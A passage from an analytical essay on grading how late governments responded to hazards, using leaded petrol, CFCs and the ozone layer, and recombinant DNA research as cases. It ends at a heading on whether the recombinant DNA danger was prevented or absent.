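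Substitutes were much less of a problem, because refiners had to produce unleaded petrol for catalytic converters anyway. Germany had no better evidence than the Americans, but it limited lead to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Researchers later found the cost to its economy insignificant.

The sufficiency date depends on which evidence a grader counts. The table uses 1976, when the American rule survived in court, as the response date. It allows two years to write a rule, about as long as the agency took.

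| What counts as enough | Sufficiency date | Lateness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evidence of harm to children with ordinary exposure | 1979: Needleman | −5 years (early) |
| Reasonable grounds, on published evidence | 1965: Patterson | 9 years |
| Reasonable grounds, had the government paid for ten years of follow-up | About 1936 | 38 years |

The first row is the industry's case, which is accurate but incomplete, because the agency did act before anyone had published the decisive study. The last row is based on the assumption that the follow-up would have found lead building up in people, which is likely given the committee's findings but not certain.

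### Ignorance that an interested party produced

The defence that "the evidence was lacking" does not distinguish evidence that nobody could have obtained from evidence that somebody chose not to seek. A grader should ask what a reasonable person in each party's position would have learned, as courts do in the English date-of-knowledge cases. For leaded petrol, the answer differs between the parties.

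Gaps in the research should not excuse a company that controls it. The grader should estimate when an independent study would have produced results and judge the company as if it knew them from then on. Officials who could have commissioned that study should be held to the same date, plus the time they would reasonably have needed to find the money. A doctor in 1930 who relied on the medical journals deserves more leniency, because Hayhurst's readers had no way of knowing who paid him.

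The rule needs a limit, or any missing study will count as proof of harm. The grader has to say which study was feasible with the methods of the time and what it would probably have found. A company that refuses to test a product may be hiding a danger or may only want to save money. Refusing is evidence of bad conduct in both cases, but it is evidence about the product only if the company had reason to fear the result. Ethyl had reason to fear it, because workers had died and its own scientists had been poisoned.

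A government can also shift the burden of proof by how it words a question. In the 1980s, British ministers asked a Medical Research Council panel whether the evidence proved that lead was doing children obvious harm. The panel's first report, in 1984, found only that any effect was small. Erik Millstone argues in the European Environment Agency's chapter that the ministers would have received a rather different answer if they had asked at what level harm first appears. Anyone judging a past response should therefore read the question an expert committee had to answer before citing its conclusion.

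Later historians have interests too. Needleman co-wrote that chapter, which praises his own work, and Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lead lawsuits. Anyone can read the documents they cite, including the company's letters and the conference record, so their facts are easier to trust than their choice of emphasis.

### How much harm

The best-known estimate for the United States comes from *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), by Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben. They calculated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead, an average of 2.6 each. People born in the late 1960s had lost an average of about six.

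The total is uncertain. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers had to reconstruct earlier exposure partly from the amount of lead in petrol. Their figures also include lead from paint, pipes and food cans, and they converted blood lead into IQ using studies that may not fully separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. The loss could be well below 824 million points and still be enormous. Counting IQ also leaves out the effects on adults, which according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) include heart disease, stroke and early death.

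### Verdicts on leaded fuel

Under the outcome standard, the response was about fifty years late. Over 6 million tons of lead went into American petrol between 1926 and 1985, and much of it is still in the soil.

Under the decision standard, the companies acted badly in 1925 because they denied the existence of alternatives they had tested and claimed the fuel was safe without checking. The Public Health Service had little power, so it deserves more blame for endorsing the fuel so soon than for failing to ban it. David Ozonoff, a public health professor, wrote in 1985 that "enough was known" in the 1920s for effective prevention. That is true of protecting workers and extending the suspension, but doubtful of a permanent ban. The EPA's 1973 decision was sound on the evidence it had, but the officials who had left the research to Ethyl deserve blame for the years before it.

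The 1926 response fares worst under the process standard. A committee of scientists told the government exactly what it didn't know and how to find out, but the government let the manufacturer take over the research. The response in the early 1970s fares much better, because officials paid for independent research, published their reasoning and defended it in court, then tightened the limit as the evidence improved.

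## What a different date would have changed: the case of CFCs

The number of years by which a response was late is only a rough guide to the harm the delay caused. Two governments can each act ten years late, and one delay may lead to thousands of deaths while the other leads to almost none. To estimate the harm, a grader needs a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened had the response come at another date. The Dutch asbestos estimate simply subtracted one total of victims from another. Atmospheric scientists have done much more elaborate work on the ozone layer. Some have modelled a world that never restricted CFCs, and others a world that began replacing them in 1975.

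The two kinds of study measure different things:

benefit of acting = harm with no response − harm that occurred

cost of delay = harm that occurred − harm with an earlier response

A response can have a large benefit and a large cost of delay at once.

### From a theory to a treaty

Molina and Rowland published their theory in June 1974. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of reactions that leaves the chlorine atom free to start again, so a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. The paper drew little immediate response. Later that year the two chemists told a meeting of the American Chemical Society that governments should ban CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray.

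Some consumers boycotted spray cans. In 1975 Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. In September 1976 Russell Peterson, who chaired President Ford's Council on Environmental Quality, called for immediate regulation. Peterson had spent 26 years as a chemist at DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, but he took the opposite view to Kehoe's on the burden of proof, saying that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty." The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased out CFC propellants, and by 1978 North American manufacturers had removed them from all but essential sprays, such as medical ones.

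Most other countries did nothing comparable, and growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, foams and solvents offset the bans on sprays. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. Two months later Joe Farman and two colleagues reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, which nobody had expected. Twenty-six countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

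The 1987 text required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs from 1989 and to halve it by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years. Under those terms alone, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising for decades. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. A study of what would have happened without the treaty therefore has to specify which version it removes. Most remove all of them, including the tightening that the treaty's scheduled scientific assessments prompted.

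### Modelling a world without controls

Researchers call this kind of study a "world avoided" study. It has five steps.

1. Choose an emissions scenario: how much of each chemical manufacturers would have made every year without controls.
2. Work out how much chlorine and bromine would have reached the stratosphere, and when. A spray can releases its gas within the year, while insulating foam holds it for decades.
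3. Run a chemistry-climate model, a computer simulation that calculates ozone, temperature and winds together.
4. Calculate how much more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground.
5. Estimate the extra skin cancers and cataracts.

For the second step, researchers usually combine all the gases into one number, the equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC):

EESC = sum over all gases of f × (Cl + 60 × Br) × concentration

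Cl and Br are the numbers of chlorine and bromine atoms in one molecule of the gas, and f is the share of the gas that has broken down by the time the air reaches the part of the stratosphere in question. Bromine is weighted more heavily because a bromine atom destroys ozone about 60 times as efficiently as a chlorine atom.

The third step needs a full model because ozone affects the air that carries it. Ozone absorbs sunlight and warms the stratosphere, so losing it cools the air and alters the winds, which changes how fast the remaining ozone disappears. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, used a model with these feedbacks to simulate the years from 1974 to 2065, assuming that production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation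 that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058. Faster-rising air had cooled that layer enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole to happen there too. A grader who extrapolated in a straight line from the first decades of damage would have missed this collapse.

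In 1996 Michael Prather and colleagues used an older, two-dimensional model whose winds could not respond to ozone loss, so they stopped the simulation when global depletion reached 10%. Morgenstern, Braesicke and colleagues (2008), in *The world avoided by the Montreal Protocol*, used a full model but held chlorine constant at 9 parts per billion, when the real atmosphere had 3.5.

| Study | Assumed growth | When chlorine reaches 9 parts per billion | Ozone loss |
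|---|---|---|---|
| Prather and colleagues | About 5% to 7% a year | About 2002 | 10% worldwide by 1999 |
| Newman and colleagues | 3% a year | About 2019 | 17% worldwide by 2020, 67% by 2065 |
| Morgenstern and colleagues | None; chlorine stays fixed | About 2030, by their estimate | More than 20% near the poles, more than 35% in the upper stratosphere |

Morgenstern and colleagues also found changes of more than 1°C in surface temperature at high latitudes, even though they left out the greenhouse effect of the extra CFCs. By estimates that Newman and colleagues cite, CFC growth of 3% to 7% a year after 1974 would have added 0.8 to 1.6 watts per square metre of warming influence by 2010. In more recent modelling, described in the science magazine Cosmos, the extra warming reaches 2.5°C by 2100. About 0.8°C of that would have come from ultraviolet damage to plants, which would have absorbed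 less carbon dioxide.

Willi and colleagues cite the US Environmental Protection Agency's modelled estimate that the full treaty would spare Americans more than 280 million cases of skin cancer, about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths and more than 45 million cases of cataracts. The agency valued these benefits at about $4.2 trillion from 1990 to 2165.

### The choice of baseline

All of these numbers depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. At 3% a year, production in 2020 would have been about four times its 1974 level, and at 7% about 22 times. In the table, the dates for reaching the same chlorine level differ by 28 years depending on whose assumptions are used.

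Newman's team assumed a modest growth rate compared with the 12% to 17% a year by which CFC production had been growing before 1974. Their assumption that growth continues until 2065 is less cautious. By then, production is nearly fifteen times its 1974 level, and nobody has cut back even though two-thirds of the ozone has gone. People would almost certainly have noticed the increase in sunburn and skin cancer well before then and demanded controls. The 2020 figure is therefore a fair estimate of what the world escaped, but the 2065 figure is better read as an extreme case that tests the physics.

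The scenario also assumes that nobody gave an early warning in 1974, so the estimated benefit includes the effects of Molina and Rowland's paper, the boycotts and the North American bans as well as those of the treaty. Estimating what the 1987 negotiators achieved requires starting from a world that already had those things, and the benefit will be smaller.

The model reproduces past ozone levels well, but it slightly overestimates total ozone, and its winds around the South Pole are too cold and last too long, which may exaggerate polar losses. The researchers also used sea temperatures from other simulations that left out the warming from the extra CFCs, about a quarter of a degree by 2010. A simpler model with different chemistry and dynamics gave similar results, which is some reassurance that the large losses are not an artifact of one model.

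Richard Stolarski, one of the co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that the treaty has worked better than he expected. His surprise is a reason not to treat its success as inevitable when choosing a baseline. But judging the timing mostly requires comparing the real world with one in which the same treaty was signed at another date, such as 1997. These three studies compare it with one in which countries never acted, so they can support the conclusion that the treaty was worth having, but not that 1987 was the right year for it.

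### Starting in 1975

Willi and colleagues moved the date earlier. In their 1975 scenario, governments required substitutes in every use where the researchers judged a switch feasible. Where no substitute was ready, people kept using CFCs until the treaty's actual phase-out. The table lists their main assumptions alongside the evidence they give.

| Use | Assumed change | Evidence that it was feasible |
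|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | 97% less CFC-11 and CFC-12 from 1975 | North America had done this by 1978 |
| Open-cell foam | Other technologies replace almost all the CFC-11 | The technologies existed in 1975 or appeared soon after |
| Insulating (closed-cell) foam | Half as much CFC from 1975 | German manufacturers announced a method in December 1989 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | HCFC-22 replaces 20% of the refrigerant from 1980 | Manufacturers already made HCFC-22 |
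| Solvents (CFC-113) | All use stops in 1975 | Bell Laboratories and AT&T announced a cleaner that could replace half of it in January 1988 |
| Servicing of equipment | A quarter less production of the main gases | Firms announced recycling machines in January 1989 |

HCFC-22 is a related gas that still contains chlorine, but it mostly breaks down in the lower atmosphere. Per kilogram, it does only about 3% as much damage to ozone as the CFC it would have replaced.

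The researchers call these assumptions conservative. They left out HFC-134a, which does not harm ozone, because nobody sold it until after the treaty, although chemists had already tested it in the 1970s. But they also assumed that developing countries would switch when everyone else did, whereas the treaty gave those countries ten extra years. This matters little because developing countries then accounted for less than 5% of use.

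In the early scenario, peak chlorine is about 20% lower than in reality over the middle latitudes and about 30% lower over the poles. Worldwide ozone loss stays well below the 5% that scientists recorded in the 1990s. Chlorine returns to its 1980 level about 20 years sooner, and the researchers suggest, more tentatively, that the Antarctic hole closes about 25 years sooner. But the hole still forms, because polar EESC passes about 2,000 parts per trillion, the level at which the hole became visible in reality. It peaks at roughly its actual level in 1985, the year Farman's team published.

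At first sight 20% looks like a poor return. Sprays made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, so cutting them by 97% would have removed about 56% of sales with that step alone. One reason for the small effect is that the scenario leaves other ozone-destroying chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride and the halons in fire extinguishers, at their historical levels. North America's real ban had also already captured part of the gain. The biggest reason is that the gases last so long. If a gas has an average lifetime of T years, the share still in the air after t years is:

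share left = e^(−t/T)

A decision made in 1975 could not have removed the CFCs already in the air. CFC-11 has an estimated atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, and CFC-12 has one of 102 years. Of the CFC-12 in the air in 1975, about 78% was still there in 2000, and about 41% will remain in 2066. For CFC-11, the shares are about 62% and 17%.

Slow decay also makes delay more harmful. The treaty was signed twelve years after the hypothetical start, and the ozone layer will recover 20 to 25 years later than it could have. On this estimate, each year of delay prolonged the damage by roughly two years. That average is for a partial early response, so it can't be extended to a treaty in 1997 without running the model again. If production had still been growing, each further year of delay would probably have prolonged the damage by more.

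The climate would also have benefited. Peak warming influence would have been about 0.12 watts per square metre lower, and over the 26 years to 2000 the world would have avoided emissions equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 16% of all the carbon dioxide people emitted in that period.

### Whether the substitutes were there

The dates in the table's right-hand column are a weakness. The table supports four of the six changes with things that existed only in part, or not at all, in the 1970s, and it uses announcements from 1988 and 1989 as evidence of what firms could have done in 1975.

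They have a reasonable defence, because firms found these substitutes quickly once the treaty made them necessary. Bell Laboratories and AT&T needed about one year of research to find a cleaner made from orange and pine oils, and American food packers agreed in May 1988 to stop using CFC-12 within a year. If a rule in 1975 had created the same pressure, the same searches might have started then. When an industry says that no substitute exists, a grader should ask whether anyone had a reason to look for one, as with the missing research on leaded petrol.

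However, this argument can be taken too far, because it would imply that every invention was available at any date. Chemists in 1988 had another decade of work in materials and electronics to draw on. Still, the result mostly holds when the doubtful assumptions are removed. The modellers found that CFC-113, CFC-114 and CFC-115 made almost no difference to the total, so the switch in solvents, which looks impossible, can be left out. CFC-11 and CFC-12 account for nearly all of the improvement, and sprays were their largest use. The evidence is strongest for the spray substitutes, since two large countries had switched by 1978.

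The scenario's start date of January 1975 is still a little too early. A government that first heard of the theory in June 1974 could not have removed CFC sprays from shops by then. North America took about four years after the warning to do this. Starting the scenario everywhere in 1978 would give a gain smaller than 20%, but still large.

### What earlier action would have cost

Willi and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their scenario. Any estimate in the 1970s would have depended on substitutes that firms had not yet chosen. They say the switch turned out to cost so little that few consumers noticed.

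With hindsight, the benefits of acting in 1975 look much larger than the costs. If acting then had added even 1% to the $4.2 trillion in American health benefits, it would have been worth $42 billion. The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, put the value of the whole American CFC industry in the 1960s at $8 billion. These figures come from different years, and the value of an industry isn't the cost of replacing its product, so the comparison gives only an order of magnitude. It suggests that a judgement based on outcomes would be the same even if the cost estimate were badly wrong.

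Ministers in 1975 could not use those figures. They also had to consider harm from the substitutes, since a hasty ban on CFCs in kitchen refrigerators could have brought back ammonia and the other gases that CFCs had replaced.

The bar for action differed greatly by use. Replacing the propellant in hair spray cost little and endangered hardly anyone, so C was small and the bar was low. Replacing the coolant in every refrigerator was a larger and less certain expense, and it had its own safety risks. The long lifetime of the gases favors acting early in both cases, because it raises d, the share of the benefit lost by waiting. The forecast that noticeable ozone loss was still decades away was a poor reason to wait, because most of the CFCs released in 1975 would still be in the atmosphere in 2000.

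Switching early could also have done harm that nobody was looking for. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of the chemicals that damage ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to reduce them only in 2016, in the Kigali Amendment. The World Meteorological Organization expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. An earlier switch to HFCs might have entrenched the problem sooner, though the 1975 scenario avoids this because it includes no HFCs.

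### Whether the treaty needed the hole

The model assumes that all countries would have acted on a theory alone, which may have been technically possible but politically impossible. Governments agreed on limits thirteen years after the theory was published but only two years after the ozone hole was reported. If they needed a visible disaster to make them act, a global treaty was not achievable in 1975, and negotiators were not to blame for the 20 to 25 years of lost recovery.

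Some evidence suggests that governments would have acted on CFCs without the discovery of the ozone hole. The United States and Canada restricted CFC sprays in the 1970s, and governments adopted the Vienna Convention before Farman's paper reported the hole. The aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine came in August and September 1987, too late to shape the text of the Montreal Protocol. This fits Benedick's view that governments acted mainly on computer models.

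We can't be sure how much the ozone hole sped up the agreement, because there is no second case to compare. The hole was in the newspapers throughout the negotiations, and the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, while the Vienna Convention two years earlier had not. Without the hole, countries would probably still have reached some agreement, but a later or weaker one.

A grader can avoid much of the uncertainty by considering a smaller step than a treaty. Any country could have copied the North American rules on sprays by itself, using products already on sale. The model also suggests that the ozone hole would have opened by about 1985 even if every country had acted early. If negotiators did need that shock, they would still have had it, and there would have been less chlorine in the air at the time.

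Willi and colleagues apply the outcome standard to the ozone hole and the decision standard to governments, and they may be too generous to the governments. The North American governments faced the same disputed theory and lack of cost estimates as everyone else, but still acted on sprays. Those uncertainties therefore excuse other governments' delay in acting on refrigerators, but not on sprays such as deodorant.

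### What the measurements show so far

Counterfactuals about the ozone layer are partly testable, because under the treaty chlorine should fall and ozone should recover on a rough schedule. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *The World Already Avoided*, put the peak in atmospheric chlorine and its equivalents at 1993, six years after the treaty was signed. The stratosphere lags behind the air below it, and ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000. They have since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

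The hole itself is a noisier measure. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles, more than twice that of the United States. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, which kept a larger area cold enough for ozone destruction.

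Chlorine barely changed between those two seasons, so anyone who declared success from the 2025 hole or failure from the 2026 hole would have been reacting to the weather. Newman, who led the 2009 study, offered a better comparison for 2026. He estimated that the same winds would have made the hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger at the chlorine levels of 2000. This small counterfactual holds the weather constant and changes only the chemistry, and it is much easier to trust than a simulation that runs to 2065.

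Researchers can also look for a pattern instead of a single measurement. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, note that earlier evidence of recovery relied largely on observations and broad comparisons with models. They looked for the pattern that falling chlorine should produce in Antarctic ozone, which helps to separate the treaty's effect from natural variation.

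The most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if governments keep their present policies. The next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due in full at the end of 2026.

The 2022 recovery dates may be too early. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because its drafters thought only about 0.5% escaped and that this use would shrink. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Communications* that found this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, the leaks would delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven), to about 2073.

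Seven years before 2073 is 2066, though, while the assessment gives 2040 for most of the world. The dates probably differ because the study dates the return of chlorine to its 1980 level, while the assessment dates the return of ozone, which climate change is expected to speed up. Two recovery dates are comparable only if both refer to the same thing. Comparing 2073 with 2040 would add 26 years to the apparent delay caused by the exemption.

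### Verdicts on the ozone response

The date when the evidence became sufficient depends on how CFCs were used, because some uses require stronger evidence than others. For sprays, 1976 is a fair choice. By then Ramanathan had identified a second harm, and an official with long experience in the industry thought the evidence was enough. For refrigeration, foam and solvents, 1985 is more defensible, because an international assessment that year established a scientific consensus that CFCs were a serious threat. The table allows two years for carrying out a measure and uses 1989, when the treaty came into force, as the response date outside North America.

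| What governments had to restrict | Sufficiency date | Response date | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprays in North America | 1976 | 1978 | None (prompt) |
| Sprays in most other industrial countries | 1976 | 1989 | 11 years |
| Refrigeration, foam and solvents | 1985 | 1989 | 2 years |
| The same uses, if the theory alone was enough | 1974 | 1989 | 13 years |

Someone who counts only a complete stop as a response would use 1996, but would also have to allow more than two years to replace every refrigerant and solvent.

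Judged by its outcome, the Montreal Protocol was a great success but came late. On any plausible baseline, it prevented losses several times larger than the ones that occurred. Earlier action could have cut the peak in chlorine by up to a fifth at middle latitudes and nearly a third over the poles, and brought recovery forward by about two decades. Earlier action could not have prevented the ozone hole, so the delay after 1974 can be blamed for the hole's extra depth and duration but not for its existence.

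Given what governments knew, the North American restrictions on CFC sprays were timely, and countries that allowed CFCs in deodorant until the late 1980s had no good excuse. It was reasonable to wait until 1985 to restrict refrigerants, but the search for substitutes should have begun in the meantime, because it was cheap and would have lowered the cost of acting later.

The treaty's process still looks good after nearly forty years, though the exemption for raw materials shows that a treaty can rely on a wrong forecast for two decades before its members fix it. When the members met in Kigali in November 2026, they had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. They agreed on $695 million for developing countries over the next three years, but not on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have too few.

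## When no harm appears: the case of recombinant DNA

Asbestos, lead and CFCs did measurable damage, so we can at least ask how much of it an earlier response would have prevented. Recombinant DNA left no such damage to measure. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments, two years later the US government imposed strict rules on the rest, and no engineered epidemic ever came. We can't tell from the absence of an epidemic whether the precautions prevented a disaster or there was never one to prevent.

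### The problem of unobserved harm

Let p be the probability, judged beforehand, that a danger is real. Let g be the probability that the precautions would stop any harm from appearing if it is. If there is no danger, no harm appears whatever anyone does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the danger was real, given that no harm appeared, is:

pg ÷ (pg + 1 − p)

Suppose p was 10%. If the precautions were 90% likely to work, the absence of harm lowers p only to 9.1%, so it is very weak evidence. If they were only 10% likely to work, it lowers p to 1.1%. The absence of harm is therefore good evidence of overreaction only when the precautions were unlikely to have prevented harm.

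The year 2000 computer bug is an easier case. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, about $100 billion of it in the United States, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Engineers could confirm that the defect was real by setting a test machine's clock forward and watching it fail. A few uncorrected systems also failed in use, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

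But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems. They relied less on computers than the United States did, and they could use software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, so the comparison makes the waste look larger than it was. Repairs to critical systems probably prevented harm, but much of the other spending did not.

Biologists in 1974 could not simulate the danger in advance, and the obvious way to find out whether a new organism was dangerous was to make it.

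### A phone call, a letter and a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. The hybrid could then go into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. On 28 June the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health. Berg consulted colleagues and that autumn postponed putting the hybrid into bacteria.

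Some reassuring evidence already existed. In the 1950s, makers of polio vaccine had grown it in monkey cells and unknowingly given several million people the monkey virus SV40. When about 100 scientists met in January 1973 to discuss tumour viruses, the available data on those people showed no change in the rate or type of cancer, although a firm answer needed a larger survey. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale told the meeting that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He thought scientists should accept some risk, even of a few deaths among themselves.

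By June 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a much easier way to splice DNA from different sources. That month, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. *Science* published their request in September, which is the best date to use for the warning. Cohen soon received requests for his materials. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some came from scientists planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, and that Berg was "really shocked".

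Berg's committee replied with a public letter in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, David Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such strains did not already have;
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

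The scientists who proposed the pause admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Other laboratories were about to do the experiments it covered, so the pause changed what happened.

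### Asilomar and the rules of 1976

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed to match the strength of containment to the estimated risk, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. At the lowest of four levels, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on leaving and filtered or burned the exhaust air. The participants thought some experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins, were too dangerous even at the highest level.

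They also agreed that protection should be strictest at first and change as knowledge improved. They admitted that they knew little about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab, and asked for people who understood infection to study this, since most molecular biologists lacked that knowledge.

NIH turned the plan into rules for the research it funded and published them in July 1976. The rules assigned each kind of experiment a level on two scales, which Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with approved carriers for the foreign DNA. EK2 and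 EK3 required weakened versions of K-12 that needed special nutrients or died in sunlight, and data showing that they could not easily survive an escape.

The NIH guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar plan, as the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledges. They applied only to federally funded researchers, though most companies chose to follow them. Congress passed none of the 16 bills introduced on the subject in 1977. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than NIH and halted all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the matter. The board, which included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. The council accepted the recommendation in February 1977.

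### The risk experiments

The case for relaxing the rules depended on whether K-12 could live in people and whether foreign DNA could make it dangerous. In 1975 British researchers fed K-12 to volunteers and found that it usually disappeared from the gut within days. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence. According to Talbot, they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

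The NIH scientists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then tried to make the feared event happen. Polyoma virus infects mice so easily that a tiny dose leaves antibodies in their blood. The team put polyoma DNA into weakened E. coli K-12, fed the bacteria to mice or injected them, and tested the mice for infection. NIH required its highest level of containment, P4, for these experiments. In 1977, Time described one of the new P4 laboratories, a white trailer behind barbed wire in Bethesda, and reported that "worst case" experiments would begin there that summer.

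The team published its results in *Science* in 1979. Mice that ate the bacteria stayed free of infection. Some forms of the spliced DNA infected mice when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. The results suggested that accidental infection from swallowing the bacteria was very unlikely, at least for this virus and host.

The historian Susan Wright distrusts these experiments. The environmental magazine Grist reports her reading of the transcript of a planning meeting, where scientists said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but be politically unwise. One called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also says that the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumours. According to Grist, the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal.

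The charge of concealment is too strong, because Rowe, Martin and colleagues published tests for tumours in hamsters in *Science* in September 1979. The complaint about the design is more convincing. An experiment on weakened K-12 can show that weakened K-12 is safe, but it can't show the same for every bacterium that might be given a foreign gene. The experiment was still the right one for the rule then under discussion, since about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12.

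### Loosening the rules

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress, gives the dates on which NIH relaxed the rules.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, exemption for those with the least potential hazard, and a procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for much of the work with K-12; many researchers needed to notify only a local committee |
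| November 1980 | Lower containment for further hosts and less notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, proposed in April 1981 to make the rules entirely voluntary. NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a plan by fellow scientist Susan Gottesman, keeping prior review for certain experiments.

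The formula for lateness also applies to removing a measure. If the evidence for relaxing the K-12 rules became sufficient at the Falmouth meeting, and a fair time to act is the 16 months or so that NIH took to turn the Asilomar plan into rules, a change was due by about October 1978. The first revision was then only two months late, but the exemption for K-12 was nearly three years late. If the evidence became sufficient only with the polyoma results of 1979, the exemption was about one year late.

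### What the caution cost

The pause lasted seven months and covered only two types of experiment. Nobody measured the value of the lost work. The rules caused a longer delay. In the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, says they set research back by "2 or 3 years at the most". This is an informed opinion from someone who helped run the system, not a calculated estimate.

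Fredrickson estimated that the controversy took at least half his time from 1976 to 1978. He also says that the rules agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled" the effort to find out how large the risks were, because they severely limited experiments. The polyoma test, for example, had to wait for a P4 laboratory.

The rules also made some scientists travel abroad for their experiments. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its work on the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, the British military research site. The trip is well documented, but it is hard to judge how much it held back medicine, because rat DNA contaminated the samples and the team copied the wrong gene.

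Insulin is a weak example of a product delayed by the rules. In 1978 Genentech, a small private company, and its academic partners produced human insulin in bacteria using a gene that chemists had built from scratch. The rules required less containment for such a gene than for DNA from human tissue. American regulators approved the product in 1982. Without the rules a rival might have succeeded somewhat earlier, but nobody has shown this, and diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

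A delay could have mattered more for growth hormone, which doctors extracted from human corpses until they found in 1985 that some batches had transmitted a fatal brain disease. But the American patients who caught it had begun treatment before 1977, too early for a recombinant version to have helped them even without the rules. The rules probably did some harm, but not much, and the evidence for the amount is poor.

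### Was the danger prevented or absent?

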